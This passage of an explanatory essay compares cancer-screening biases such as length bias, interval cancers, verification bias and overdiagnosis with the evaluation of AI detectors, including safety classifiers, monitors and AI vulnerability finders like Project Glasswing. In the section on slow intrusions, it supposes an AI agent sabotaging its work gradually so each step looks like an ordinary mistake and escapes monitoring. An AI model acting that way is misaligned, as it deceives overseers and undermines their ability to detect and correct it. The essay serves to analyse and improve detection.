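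When someone misuses an AI system, the number of attempts matters as much as how long the misuse lasts. If a monitor detects each harmful request independently with a 5% probability, it has a 99% chance of catching an account that sends 100 of them and a 5% chance of catching an account that sends one. It will mostly catch accounts that send many harmful requests. It is unclear whether those are the dangerous ones, because someone who knows exactly what they need may only have to ask once.

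Slow intrusions into computer networks can be very dangerous. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), an annual report from Google's incident-response company, gives the median dwell time of the intrusions the company investigated, which is the number of days an attacker was inside before being detected. The median was 122 days for espionage and nine for ransomware, in which criminals lock up a victim's data and demand payment. If investigators swept every network once a year, they would be roughly 14 times as likely to catch a 122-day intrusion in progress as a nine-day one, and they would miss most ransomware intrusions.

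Such a sweep could have the opposite bias from a mammogram. If the slow cases do the most harm, the sweep finds cases that are worse than average, and comparing their outcomes with those of other cases makes the detector look less useful than it is. But ransomware also does serious harm, so the direction of the bias depends on how one weighs stolen secrets against a hospital that can't open its records.

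An intrusion can also last a long time without being detectable for long. Mandiant's executive edition, *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), describes intrusions that lasted 393 days on average and used BRICKSTORM, a stealthy program that gives attackers continuing access. The attackers put it on equipment that can't run the usual detection software, so that software could never detect it. Unlike tumours, attackers can choose where to hide. An AI agent that sabotaged its work a little at a time might be just as hard to catch if each step looked like an ordinary mistake.

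### Counting what surfaces after a clean scan

An interval case is one that comes to light on its own, either after a scan that missed it or between scans. Counting these cases shows what is absent from the detector's own findings. *Incidence, Characteristics, and Outcomes of Interval Breast Cancers* (Niraula, Biswanger and colleagues, 2020) counted them among 69,025 women in a screening programme. Interval cancers made up a quarter of the breast cancers in routinely screened women. They were six times as likely as screen-detected cancers to be grade III, the most abnormal grade, and the hazard of dying from breast cancer was 3.5 times as high.

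If length bias is present, the cancers that appear soonest after a clean mammogram should be the worst. *Comparison of Mortality Among Participants of Women's Health Initiative Trials* found this pattern. Cancers that appeared within a year killed a larger share of patients than screen-detected cancers did, while those that appeared between one and 2.5 years later showed no clear difference. After adjustment for tumour type and some other factors, the risk of dying from breast cancer was 69% higher in the early group than in the screen-detected group. Adjusting for tumour size and spread to the lymph nodes as well reduced the difference to 34%, which could be due to chance.

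However, Song, Tran and colleagues (2024) found in *Risk Factors and Mortality Among Women With Interval Breast Cancer* that overall mortality was similar for interval and screen-detected cancers among 18,194 Korean women. Women with dense breasts were more likely to have interval cancers. Dense tissue can hide a tumour on a mammogram, so some of their interval cancers may have been ordinary tumours that the scan missed.

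Comparisons with unscreened women also give mixed results. In the worked example, interval cases are deadlier than the average case in an unscreened population, at 52% against 35%. *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers* describes a small Barcelona study that fits this. Five years after diagnosis, 64% of women with interval cancers were alive and free of disease, against 79% of women diagnosed through symptoms and 88% of those diagnosed by screening. But in a Norwegian study from the same review, women with interval cancers survived about as well as women not yet invited to screening. Women who attend screening may also see a doctor sooner when they notice a lump. Alternatively, many of the slow tumours found by screening may never have gone on to cause symptoms, so finding them didn't change the mix of cancers that do.

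Counting every interval case as a miss also overstates how much a detector misses. The scan in the worked example was perfect, yet 110 of the 200 cases were found between scans because they started after one scan and caused symptoms before the next. Radiologists can check the previous mammogram to see whether the tumour was already visible. This check is easier in software because developers normally keep every old version of a program, so evaluators can see whether a flaw was there on the day of the scan and rerun the detector on that version.

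For an AI vulnerability finder, the interval cases are flaws that other people report, or attackers exploit, in code the tool had passed. For a safety classifier, they are injuries that people trace to conversations it let through, and for a monitor, they are incidents that raised no alert. Few evaluations of AI detectors count interval cases, though the MASAI trial of AI-supported mammography did. Even in conventional screening, *Use of population-based cancer registry data to evaluate organized breast cancer screening*, a 2026 review of European programmes, found few studies that reported deaths separately for interval cancers, and their definitions were inconsistent.

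The security industry has a rough equivalent. Of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, the victims found 52% themselves. Outsiders such as the police told them about another 34%, and the attackers announced the remaining 14%, usually with a ransom note. So nearly half were discovered without the victim's own detectors. The count is incomplete because some intrusions, such as the copying of a database, may never be noticed.

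### When people check only the flags

Interval cases are often the only evidence of what a detector missed, because people seldom check the cases it passed. Surgeons don't take biopsies from women with clear mammograms, and companies have little reason to pay staff to read conversations that a classifier labeled harmless. When the detector's result determines which cases people check, the resulting error is called verification bias.

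Suppose 100 of a million conversations are harmful, and a classifier flags 60 of them along with 5,000 harmless ones. Its true sensitivity is 60%. If reviewers check only the flagged conversations, they find those 60 harmful ones and no others, so the classifier appears to have caught every harmful one.

Checking a few of the other conversations may not help much. Suppose user complaints lead the reviewers to 1,000 conversations that the classifier had passed, and five are harmful.

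| Measure | All conversations | Checked conversations only |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 60 of 100 (60%) | 60 of 65 (92%) |
| Specificity | 994,900 of 999,900 (99.5%) | 995 of 5,995 (17%) |

Sensitivity looks much higher than it is, and specificity much lower, because the reviewers have checked every flagged conversation but only about one in a thousand of the others. The specificity figure is so bad that somebody would probably notice the mistake, but a sensitivity of 92% looks good, so it is more likely to go unquestioned. Reviewers can avoid the problem by also checking a random sample of unflagged conversations, if the sample is large enough to contain some misses.

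### Test sets built from caught cases

Benchmarks can have this problem too, even though their designers know the right answer to every question, because the questions often come from cases that an earlier detector caught. Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) built *HoF-Bench* from 95 vulnerabilities that an AI system had found in eight software projects, including the encryption library OpenSSL. Each vulnerability has a CVE number, which identifies it in a public register. The system belongs to AISLE, a security company that everyone who wrote the paper was affiliated with.

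For each vulnerability, the benchmark gives a model the old code and names one to seven files to examine, including the one with the flaw. The model must identify that flaw and correctly explain why it is a flaw and what its consequences are. Simecek and colleagues tested ten inexpensive models and deliberately left out the most capable ones. With four attempts at each task, the best model found 65 of the 95 vulnerabilities.

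Every task contains a real vulnerability, so the benchmark measures sensitivity but can't measure precision or the false positive rate, as the paper points out. The models reported an average of 3.4 to 4.1 separate problems for every known vulnerability they found, which gives some idea of the work involved in checking their reports. The extra reports could be false alarms or unrecorded real flaws, and nobody checked which.

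The 95 vulnerabilities are also a sample of what AISLE's system can find. Suppose one new tool finds 70 of them and nothing else, and another finds 30 of them plus 100 serious flaws that everyone had missed. The first tool would score 70 on the benchmark and the second would score 30. A developer who used this score to improve a tool would make it more like AISLE's. Simecek and colleagues acknowledge that they sampled one company's discoveries and suggest comparing them with a wider census of AI-found vulnerabilities kept at Berkeley.

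Even within this sample, some flaws were much easier to find than others. With a short briefing on the code, all ten models found 21 of the vulnerabilities, and all ten missed 11 others. Eighteen of the 21 were in JavaScript or PHP, languages common in web applications. Nine of the 11 were in C, the language of OpenSSL and the other infrastructure projects in the test. The typical model found 81% of the JavaScript flaws but only 31% of the C flaws.

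The type of flaw doesn't explain this. When the flaw was in how a program checks identity and permissions, an average of 8.1 of the ten models found it in JavaScript, compared with 3.0 in C. A count of findings from such models would therefore reflect flaws in web applications more fully than flaws in the infrastructure beneath them.

Each model found about 12 to 20 more vulnerabilities in four attempts than in one, much as more frequent scans catch cases with shorter windows. Using different models also helped, because they missed different vulnerabilities. One attempt by each of the four leading models would be expected to find 68, slightly more than the 65 from four attempts by the best model alone. All the runs together found 85 but missed ten that AISLE's system had found.

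Simecek and colleagues mention two benchmarks that choose their cases differently. RealVuln uses programs that people made vulnerable on purpose, so it doesn't depend on an earlier detector, but it contains only the kinds of flaw that someone thought to plant. RepoPairBench pairs vulnerable code with the repaired version, so it can test whether a tool stops reporting a flaw once it is fixed.

### Why attackers' dwell time fell

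A detection measure can also improve because the mix of cases has changed over time, even if detection itself has not improved. According to Mandiant, median dwell time fell from 416 days in 2011 to 10 in 2023. The company has presented this as progress, and Kutscher (2022) wrote in *M-Trends 2022* that organisations were detecting attacks faster.

But ransomware became more common over part of that period, and ransomware attackers want their victims to know about them. In 2025 the attackers revealed 44% of the ransomware cases that Mandiant investigated. The median dwell time in those cases was five days, compared with 12 days when victims found the ransomware intruders themselves. Measured by dwell time, ransom notes revealed intrusions faster than security teams did, but the notes arrived after the harm was done. Similarly, if more of a hospital's patients had fast-growing tumours, the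 hospital could report that tumours were coming to light sooner.

The ransomware shares in this table come from SecurityWeek's *Breaches Detected Faster, But Ransomware Surge a Major Factor* for 2019 and 2020, SiliconANGLE (2024) for 2022 and 2023, and Mandiant for 2025:

| Year | Ransomware share of cases | Median dwell time |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 14% | 56 days |
| 2020 | 25% | 24 days |
| 2022 | 18% | 16 days |
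| 2023 | 23% | 10 days |
| 2025 | 13% | 14 days |

Dwell time fell sharply in both of the years when the table shows ransomware rising, and Mandiant called the 2020 surge a "major factor" in the decline. The median that year was five days for ransomware and 45 for everything else. If those two medians had stayed the same while the ransomware share rose from 14% to 25%, the overall median would have fallen from about 35 days to 27, assuming a constant daily chance of detection within each group. That drop is much smaller than the actual fall from 56 days to 24.

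Something else must have changed too, because ransomware had almost the same share of cases in 2019 and 2025, yet median dwell time fell from 56 days to 14. Better detection is a plausible reason. Dark Reading reported that dwell time for attacks other than ransomware fell from 45 days to 36 in 2021. But other quick, noisy crimes, such as stealing data and threatening to publish it, may also have become more common.

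Median dwell time is still hard to interpret when cases are split by who found them. SecurityWeek's *Attacker Dwell Times Down, But No Consistent Correlation to Breach Impact* reports that in 2021 the overall median fell from 24 days to 21, while the median for intrusions that victims found themselves rose from 12 to 18. SecurityWeek suggests that attackers may have been getting better at hiding. Victims may also have been getting better at finding long-hidden intruders, which would raise the median too.

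An intruder who has been hiding for a year adds a long dwell time to the data only if somebody finds them, so a better detector can raise the median dwell time. This may have happened in 2025, when the overall median rose from 11 days to 14 and the share of intrusions that victims found themselves rose from 43% to 52%. Mandiant attributes the longer median largely to long-running espionage and to North Koreans who had taken IT jobs under false identities.

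## Overdiagnosis: correct findings that would never have caused harm

*Screening and overdiagnosis* (Bulliard and Chiolero, 2015) gives two definitions of overdiagnosis, the extreme case of length bias. The original definition covered disease that would be inconsequential in any patient. The later one, which epidemiologists use, covers any condition that would have caused no trouble in the particular patient's lifetime. By this definition, even a dangerous tumour is overdiagnosed if the patient would have died of a heart attack before noticing it.

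Overdiagnosis therefore depends on the patient as well as the disease. Suppose a scan finds the same kind of tumour in middle-aged and very old patients, ten years before it would cause symptoms. If other causes kill 0.5% of the middle-aged patients each year, about 5 in 100 would die before the symptoms began. If they kill 10% of the very old patients each year, about 65 in 100 would.

Several other results are easy to confuse with overdiagnosis:

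| Result | Is there a real case? | What would have happened without the test |
|---|---|---|
| Overdiagnosis | Yes | No symptoms before the person died of something else |
| Early finding with a long lead time | Yes | Symptoms, perhaps many years later |
| False positive | No, and further tests show this | Nothing |
| Classification error | No, but the confirming test was wrong too | Nothing |
| Widened definition | Only under the new definition | Depends on how far the definition moved |

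More careful checking can remove false positives and classification errors, but not overdiagnosis, because an overdiagnosed finding is correct, as when a pathologist confirms a tumour that would never have caused harm. Even specialists confuse these problems. *Quantifying machine learning-induced overdiagnosis in sepsis* (Fedyukova, Pires and Capurro, 2021) cites as overdiagnosis a study in which 30% of people diagnosed with asthma turned out not to have it, which is closer to a classification error.

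Bulliard and Chiolero count widened definitions as a subtler form of overdiagnosis. If doctors lower the blood pressure threshold for hypertension, they gain many new patients, few of whom would ever have had a stroke. Keeping this form separate is useful because the number of patients can jump overnight without anybody taking a new reading. The makers of a safety classifier could do the same by adding milder material to their definition of harmful content.

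### Why a single case can't settle it

Doctors can almost never tell which of their patients a test has overdiagnosed. Ruth Etzioni and Roman Gulati explain in The Cancer Letter's *Estimating overdiagnosis is hard* that someone would have to withhold treatment and wait to see whether the patient died of something else before symptoms appeared. In practice, doctors treat the tumour, and a patient who is well ten years after surgery looks the same whether the surgeon removed a lethal tumour or a harmless one.

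Some doctors offer active surveillance, which means monitoring a small tumour and operating only if it grows. This partly shows how untreated tumours behave. But a tumour that hasn't grown in five years may grow in the sixth, so doctors can't be sure whether it will ever cause harm until the patient dies.

Fedyukova and colleagues tried to identify likely cases of overdiagnosis while developing a model that predicted sepsis from a patient's first 24 hours in intensive care. They took 1,421 patients whom the model had classified correctly and grouped them by the sequence of tests and treatments they received. In two of the groups, most patients didn't have sepsis, and those who did were not measurably sicker or more likely to die than the rest. The researchers counted the 29 sepsis patients in these groups, 4.3% of the sepsis cases they analysed, as potentially overdiagnosed. But every patient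 in the analysis had received some treatment, so the 29 may have done well because the treatment worked.

### How overdiagnosis flatters accuracy

An overdiagnosed case counts as a correct flag, so overdiagnosis can raise a detector's accuracy scores. *Methodologic Overview of Screening Studies* (Lee, 2023) gives an example with 1,000 people. Of these, 150 have the disease according to pathology, but it would never harm 50 of them. The test flags 140 of the 150, including all 50 harmless cases, and it also flags 130 healthy people.

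| Measure | Counting all disease that pathology confirms | Counting only disease that would cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 140 of 150 (93%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |
| Specificity | 720 of 850 (85%) | 720 of 900 (80%) |
| Positive predictive value | 140 of 270 (52%) | 90 of 270 (33%) |

The test flags the same 270 people in both columns. About half of the flags are correct according to pathology, but only a third point to disease that would have caused harm.

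Suppose the manufacturer makes the test more sensitive, and it flags another 100 people whose disease is real, harmless and too small for anyone to have found before. Measured against pathology, sensitivity rises to 96% and predictive value to 65%, although specificity falls to 83%. Measured against harm, sensitivity stays at 90% and predictive value falls to 24%. The new test would probably look better in a comparison based on pathology, even though it finds no more harmful disease.

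In a real evaluation, nobody could fill in the right-hand column, because nobody knows which 50 cases are harmless. *Using Evidence to Combat Overdiagnosis and Overtreatment* (Moynihan, Henry and Moons, 2014) points out that evaluations usually assess whether a test can distinguish disease from no disease, not whether it finds disease at a stage that matters to the patient. AI benchmarks that score a detector against confirmed cases also use the left-hand column.

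### Thyroid cancer in South Korea

The best-known example of overdiagnosis comes from South Korea. In 1999 the government began a national cancer screening programme that did not cover thyroid cancer. According to The ASCO Post's *South Korean Study Sparks Warnings About the Hazards of Overscreening*, clinics already owned ultrasound machines and often offered a thyroid scan anyway for an extra $30 to $50. *Decreasing trends in thyroid cancer incidence in South Korea* (Oh, Lim and colleagues, 2021) reports that yearly diagnoses rose from 6.3 per 100,000 people in 1999 to 63.4 in 2012.

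Park, Oh and colleagues (2016), in *Association between screening and the thyroid cancer “epidemic” in South Korea*, examined the records of 5,796 patients diagnosed in 1999, 2005 or 2008. Tumours under 20 mm accounted for 94% of the increase in diagnosed tumours, and the median size fell from 18 mm to 8 mm. The rate of tumours of 30 mm or more found through symptoms did not change, although it should have risen if the disease itself had become much more common.

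In *Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2020) counted new cases and deaths among Korean adults. The last column is the ratio of the two.

| Year | New cases | Deaths from thyroid cancer | Deaths per 1,000 new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 15,943 | 322 | 20 |
| 2009 | 32,480 | 342 | 11 |
| 2012 | 44,174 | 358 | 8 |
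| 2015 | 25,165 | 331 | 13 |

The number of new cases nearly tripled in six years, while deaths hardly changed even though the population was growing and ageing. About 93% of patients had surgery. When findings rise sharply and deaths stay flat, the usual explanation is overdiagnosis. Anyone reading only the last column would think that care had become more than twice as good by 2012 and then much worse.

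Differences between rich and poor Koreans also suggest overdiagnosis. In 2012, the richest fifth of adults had more screening and 148 thyroid cancer diagnoses per 100,000 people, compared with 85 for the poorest fifth. Yet between 2011 and 2015, thyroid cancer killed slightly fewer of the richest fifth, at 0.7 per 100,000 a year compared with 1.0 for the poorest. Wealth probably protects people in ways other than screening, because Kang and colleagues found that richer Koreans also had lower death rates from lung cancer and stroke. Unlike with thyroid cancer, they had fewer diagnoses of those two diseases as well.

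*Long-Term Changes in the Mortality Rates of Thyroid Cancer in Korea* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2023) found that the age-adjusted death rate rose from 0.19 per 100,000 in 1985 to 0.77 in 2002, then fell to 0.36 in 2020, so saying that deaths stayed flat is a simplification. Screening might have caused some of that fall. Even if screening caused all of it, it prevented about 0.4 deaths per 100,000 people a year, while yearly diagnoses had risen by 57 per 100,000 at the peak, which would be well over 100 extra diagnoses for each death prevented. This ratio is rough because the death and diagnosis figures come from studies that adjust for age differently.

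Diagnoses began to fall after 2012, before critics of thyroid screening, some of them Korean doctors, drew wide attention to overdiagnosis in 2014. Oh and colleagues note this timing and suggest that new guidelines on which thyroid lumps to examine may have caused the fall. If most of the tumours no longer being diagnosed had been dangerous, deaths should eventually have risen, but the death rate was still falling in 2020. This is stronger evidence than three years of stable deaths would be, because thyroid cancer can take many years to kill.

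Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) are more worried, and suggest in *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue* that doctors may now be overlooking high-risk patients. They followed 434,228 patients and grouped them by year of diagnosis. Thyroid cancer deaths per 1,000 person-years fell from 1.94 among patients diagnosed in 2005 to 0.76 among those diagnosed in 2013, then rose to 2.70 among those diagnosed in 2018.

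But this is a death rate among patients, so it has the same weakness as survival. When doctors stop diagnosing harmless tumours, the remaining patients are sicker on average, and the rate rises even if no additional person dies. Diagnoses fell by a little less than half, which could roughly double the rate, but the rate more than tripled. Short follow-up is another likely reason for the rise. The study ended in 2019, so it followed the 2018 patients for two years at most, and the rate looks high over a short period because patients with very advanced cancer tend to die soon after diagnosis. Doctors may still be missing some dangerous cancers.

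Diagnoses have since risen part of the way back, to 35,440 in 2023, according to Jung and Jung (2026) in *Epidemiological Trends, Inter-Cancer Correlations, and Incidence Projections for 61 Cancer Types*. *Long-Term Cancer Incidence Trends in Korea (2001–2020)* left thyroid cancer out of its main results because the trend mostly reflects how hard doctors looked for it.

Carter (2017) warns in *Overdiagnosis* that incidence alone can't establish overdiagnosis, and that researchers also need data on the benefits and harms of diagnosis. Korea has unusually good data of this kind. In most places the increase in diagnoses is smaller, and a real rise in disease or better treatment could explain much more of the pattern.

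### Estimating how much there is

Researchers have two main methods for estimating overdiagnosis. The excess-incidence method subtracts the number of cancers expected without screening from the number found with it. But screening also brings forward the diagnosis of cancers that would have appeared later, so at first the difference includes those cancers as well as the overdiagnosed ones.

Suppose two equal groups of people each have 100 cancers a year that would cause symptoms. One group is screened for five years, which finds every such cancer two years early, plus 10 harmless ones a year. When screening stops, the unscreened group has had 500 diagnoses. The screened group has had 750, made up of the same 500, another 200 brought forward from the next two years and 50 overdiagnosed cancers. Over the next two years, the unscreened group has 200 more diagnoses and the screened group has none,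 so the difference falls from 250 to 50, which is the true number of overdiagnosed cancers.

Researchers who can't wait have to guess the lead time and subtract the cancers they think screening brought forward. The table shows how different choices change the estimate for these two groups:

| When and how researchers compare the groups | Cancers counted as overdiagnosed | Divided by | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
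| When screening stops, ignoring lead time | 250 | 500 in the unscreened group | 50% |
| When screening stops, assuming a lead time of 1 year | 150 | 500 in the unscreened group | 30% |
| When screening stops, assuming a lead time of 2.5 years | 0 | 500 in the unscreened group | 0% |
| Two years later | 50 | 750 in the screened group | 7% |
| Twenty years after screening began | 50 | 2,050 in the screened group | 2% |

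The last two rows both have the right number of overdiagnosed cancers, and they differ only because cancers keep appearing long after screening has stopped. Etzioni and Gulati think a valid estimate is most likely to come from a trial that stops screening and then follows both groups for long enough. If the unscreened group starts having scans when the trial ends, some of its cancers will be overdiagnosed too, which shrinks the difference between the groups.

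Outside trials, there is usually no unscreened group, so researchers have to estimate how many cancers there would have been without screening. Etzioni and Gulati say that some of these estimates amount to guesses that nobody can check. For example, the Norwegian breast screening model in *Quality‐adjusted life years in the presence and absence of organized mammographic screening* assumes that the incidence of cancers that were not overdiagnosed stayed at its 1980–1985 level. If breast cancer has really become more common since then, the model would count some of the additional cases as overdiagnosis.

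The other method is lead-time modelling. Researchers first estimate how widely lead times vary, then use life tables to work out how many people would die of something else before symptoms appeared:

overdiagnosed share = probability that lead time is longer than the time until death from another cause

The longest lead times matter most but are the hardest to observe. Most published models have no separate category for tumours that never progress, and critics consider this a reason to reject the method. Etzioni and Gulati reply that the calculation needn't distinguish a tumour that would take 80 years to cause symptoms from one that never would, because the patient dies of another cause first in both cases. A model can therefore give a reasonable answer if it allows for enough very long lead times. They concede that researchers should try several assumptions about the spread of lead times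 and check that the data are sufficient to distinguish them.

The term "lead time" can mean two things. Some researchers average lead time only over cancers that would have caused symptoms in the patient's lifetime, which gives about one year for mammography. Others include overdiagnosed cancers and calculate when each would have caused symptoms if the patient had lived long enough, which gives two to seven years. Using the longer figure to correct an excess-incidence estimate may subtract the overdiagnosis along with the lead time, as in the 0% row of the table.

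This helps explain why published estimates of overdiagnosis from mammography range from 0 to 75%. The studies also differ in what they count. Fedyukova and colleagues cite a Danish estimate of 24% to 48%, which includes ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts. At the lower end, *Absolute numbers of lives saved and overdiagnosis in breast cancer screening* puts overdiagnosis at about 12% of the cancers diagnosed in the screened group of a randomised trial. For every 1,000 women screened over 20 years, it estimates 4.3 overdiagnosed cancers and 8.8 lives saved, or about one overdiagnosed woman for every two lives saved. Bulliard and Chiolero discuss a figure of three overdiagnosed women for every life saved, about six times that ratio. They add that even people who accept the same ratio may disagree about whether screening is worthwhile.

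### The popularity paradox

Overdiagnosis makes screening more popular, because the people it harms usually believe that it saved them. This is known as the popularity paradox.

An example from Lee shows how large the effect can be. Without screening, 1,000 people are diagnosed with cancer and 900 of them die of it within ten years. Screening adds 1,000 overdiagnosed people but prevents no deaths. Now 1,100 of the 2,000 people diagnosed survive, so ten-year survival rises from 10% to 55%. If screening had overdiagnosed 2,000 people instead, 2,100 of 3,000 would survive, a rate of 70%.

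Each of the additional survivors learned from a test that they had cancer, was treated and is still alive. They can reasonably think that the test saved their life, and their doctors probably agree. A patient who has complications from surgery may still think the surgery was worth it. Hardly any victims of overdiagnosis can come forward, because they can rarely know that they were overdiagnosed. But people whose relatives died of a cancer that nobody looked for have an obvious reason to support screening.

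Despite the paradox, some grateful patients may be right that screening saved them. If the low mammography estimate is correct, screening saves about twice as many women as it overdiagnoses. But you can't tell from testimonials whether a programme is that good or saves nobody, and a worse programme may well produce more testimonials. A company that fixes a thousand flaws found by an AI tool and then has a year without a break-in has much the same difficulty judging how much the tool helped.

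### Applying the idea to AI detectors

To say whether an AI detector overdiagnoses, we have to specify who could be harmed, over what period, and compared with what. In cancer screening, the definition of overdiagnosis mostly covers this. The harm is to the patient, the period is the rest of the patient's life, and the comparison is with waiting for symptoms. These answers don't automatically apply to AI detectors.

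The number of findings that count as harmless depends on whose harm is included. A tumour harms the person who has it, but a software flaw is present on every machine that runs the program. The flaw may be harmless to the company that scanned for it, because that company has switched off the affected feature, but still let attackers into many other companies. Similarly, a chatbot's answer may not harm the user who asked for it but may help that user injure somebody else.

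The length of the follow-up period matters because software has no natural lifespan. The closest equivalent to a patient's death from other causes is the day the last user stops running the program, and nobody knows that date in advance. If researchers follow a set of unfixed flaws for only one year, they may classify many of them as harmless even though attackers will exploit them in the fifth year. A short follow-up period makes overdiagnosis look more common than it is.

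The comparison is the hardest of the three. Suppose one team's detector finds a flaw that a second team would otherwise have found and had fixed before any attack. The finding counts as overdiagnosis compared with a world that lacks only the first team's detector, but not compared with one in which nobody is looking. A software flaw can come to light harmlessly in somebody else's report, whereas a patient whose tumour doctors miss usually finds out through symptoms, which are already a harm.

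Acting on a finding also hides what would have happened if nobody had acted. *Artificial intelligence for clinical decision support in neurology* (Pedersen, Verspoor and colleagues, 2020) draws on the Korean experience to propose training medical AI on patient outcomes instead of diagnoses, and argues that this avoids overdiagnosis. It should help, but outcomes depend on treatment. If surgeons nearly always remove a certain kind of dangerous tumour in time, a model trained on the results could learn that the tumour is harmless. A model could make the same mistake if it were trained on flaws that developers fixed before anyone attacked, or on requests that a classifier blocked.

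## How many AI-found vulnerabilities would have caused harm

Vulnerability finders have some of the best public records of any AI detectors. Some companies publish running totals of the vulnerabilities their models find, and others list the flaws that attackers use. Comparing the two gives a rough test of overdiagnosis, which here means finding a real vulnerability that nobody would ever have exploited.

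The best-documented case is Project Glasswing, which the AI company Anthropic launched in April 2026. Anthropic and about 50 partners used Claude Mythos Preview, a model not available to the public, to search important software for vulnerabilities.

### The Glasswing funnel

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (22 May 2026 update) describes a scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model produced 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical severity. Outside security firms, and occasionally Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of those. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and 1,094 (62.4%) to be of high or critical severity.

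Anthropic had also reported 1,596 findings to the software's maintainers, who had patched 97. These reports are a different group from the 1,587 real findings, because they cover all levels of severity and most had not been checked. According to Garrity (2026), *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, an analysis for the security company VulnCheck, Anthropic had validated 467 of the reports and sent the other 1,129 unchecked at the maintainers' request.

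Anthropic (2026) has since updated the totals on a public dashboard. The May figure for confirmed findings of all severities comes from eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags*.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed as real by outside firms | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
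| Reported without checking (included above) | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Maintainers had patched 6% of the reported findings by May and 12% by November. The low share doesn't show that the other flaws were harmless, because a backlog can delay fixes for dangerous flaws as well as trivial ones. In May, Anthropic explained that many reports were recent, that it was probably missing some patches and that maintainers had more reports than they could handle.

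The confirmed findings aren't all dangerous either. By November the outside firms had confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 findings they had reviewed. Anthropic calls this the true positive rate, and its *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that it includes duplicates and "won't fix" findings. A "won't fix" finding is a real bug that the maintainers are unlikely to repair, for example because it is in code that attackers can't normally reach. If the maintainers have judged correctly, such a finding is close to overdiagnosis.

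A model's severity ratings may not reliably identify the findings that matter, because people disagree with them. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Claude's and the maintainers' ratings of the same findings. Claude rated 91.5% of the findings high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%.

Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable sign of impact than the true positive rate, although it lags behind. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, which doesn't match the dashboard's 629, and says this looks like a "staggering failure". Anthropic defines a duplicate in the ledger as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of its own findings, so the 1,670 duplicates don't support VulnCheck's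 claim that other people are finding the flaws first. Maintainers had patched 18 of the published findings before Anthropic reported them, which is better evidence of rediscovery.

### Real bugs that aren't vulnerabilities

The maintainers of curl, the data-transfer tool, have published unusually detailed verdicts on AI reports. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes what happened after they signed up for a free Anthropic scanning service. In early November the service sent them 45 claimed vulnerabilities, which they sorted as follows:

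| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Real problem, but "just a bug" | 36 |
| Not even a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The scanner correctly identified a problem in 41 of the 45 cases (91%), close to Glasswing's true positive rate, but only 11% of the reports described a vulnerability. A count of real problems would be eight times the number of vulnerabilities.

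If a case means a flaw that an attacker could use, the 36 ordinary bugs are closer to classification errors, because the maintainers decided they were not cases. Overdiagnosis in the strict sense could only occur among the remaining five.

These proportions may not hold elsewhere. The curl maintainers had recently become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, so they would have accepted more of the 45 a year earlier. Their code has also had far more scrutiny than most. Earlier in 2026, about 43% of the vulnerability reports they received turned out to be ordinary bugs, roughly half the share in this batch. Stenberg argues in *ignore the slop* (2026) that AI reports are now mostly accurate, but that AI, like human reporters, is still bad at telling a bug from a vulnerability.

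AI tools have found real vulnerabilities in curl. Its maintainers confirmed 81 vulnerabilities between January and mid-November, and all of the hundreds of reports they received in recent months involved AI to some extent.

Stenberg also observes that AI tools tend to find problems that no user has run into. This makes a bug less urgent, but it is weaker evidence that a vulnerability would cause no harm, since attackers deliberately send input that ordinary users never would.

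The curl case also shows why patches are an imperfect measure of prevented harm. By 18 November the maintainers had dealt with 30 of the 41 real problems, and at least 25 of those 30 were not vulnerabilities. Maintainers fix bugs to make their software work, whether or not an attacker could exploit them.

Some finders sort their findings more thoroughly before reporting them. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and its owner Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 reports in *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026) that one team removed duplicates, and seven researchers then confirmed each remaining problem by hand and worked out a fix. This took about two days per project. By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99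 problems, and 14 of those fixes had reached users in an official release.

The pilot's 56% fix rate was much higher than Glasswing's 12%, though the pilot was small and its reports included suggested repairs. The totals don't show how many of the discarded findings were wrong, repeated, or real but unimportant, and only the last group is relevant to overdiagnosis.

Building a working attack gives researchers stronger evidence that a vulnerability could cause harm. Zhang (2026), in *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports*, used the same Microsoft system on Linux. This produced 59 bug reports, 38 accepted fixes and eight working exploits that let an ordinary user of a machine take full control of it. The exploits prove that those eight flaws could do damage, but not that any criminal would have found and used them.

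### What attackers actually used

Security companies and governments watch for attacks and list the vulnerabilities attackers use in catalogues of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs). The best-known catalogue belongs to CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, and VulnCheck keeps a larger one.

Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, checked 1,061 published vulnerabilities credited to AI-assisted discovery against VulnCheck's catalogue and found that attackers had used 14 of them (1.3%). Attackers had used one of Glasswing's 126 vulnerabilities and, according to VulnCheck, two of 442 by November. The list of AI discoveries combines Garrity's own record of Glasswing's findings with a record kept at Berkeley (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*).

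These numbers are small, so the long-run shares are uncertain. With one case in 126, the share could plausibly be from almost zero to about 4%, and with 14 in 1,061, it could be between 0.7% and 2.2%.

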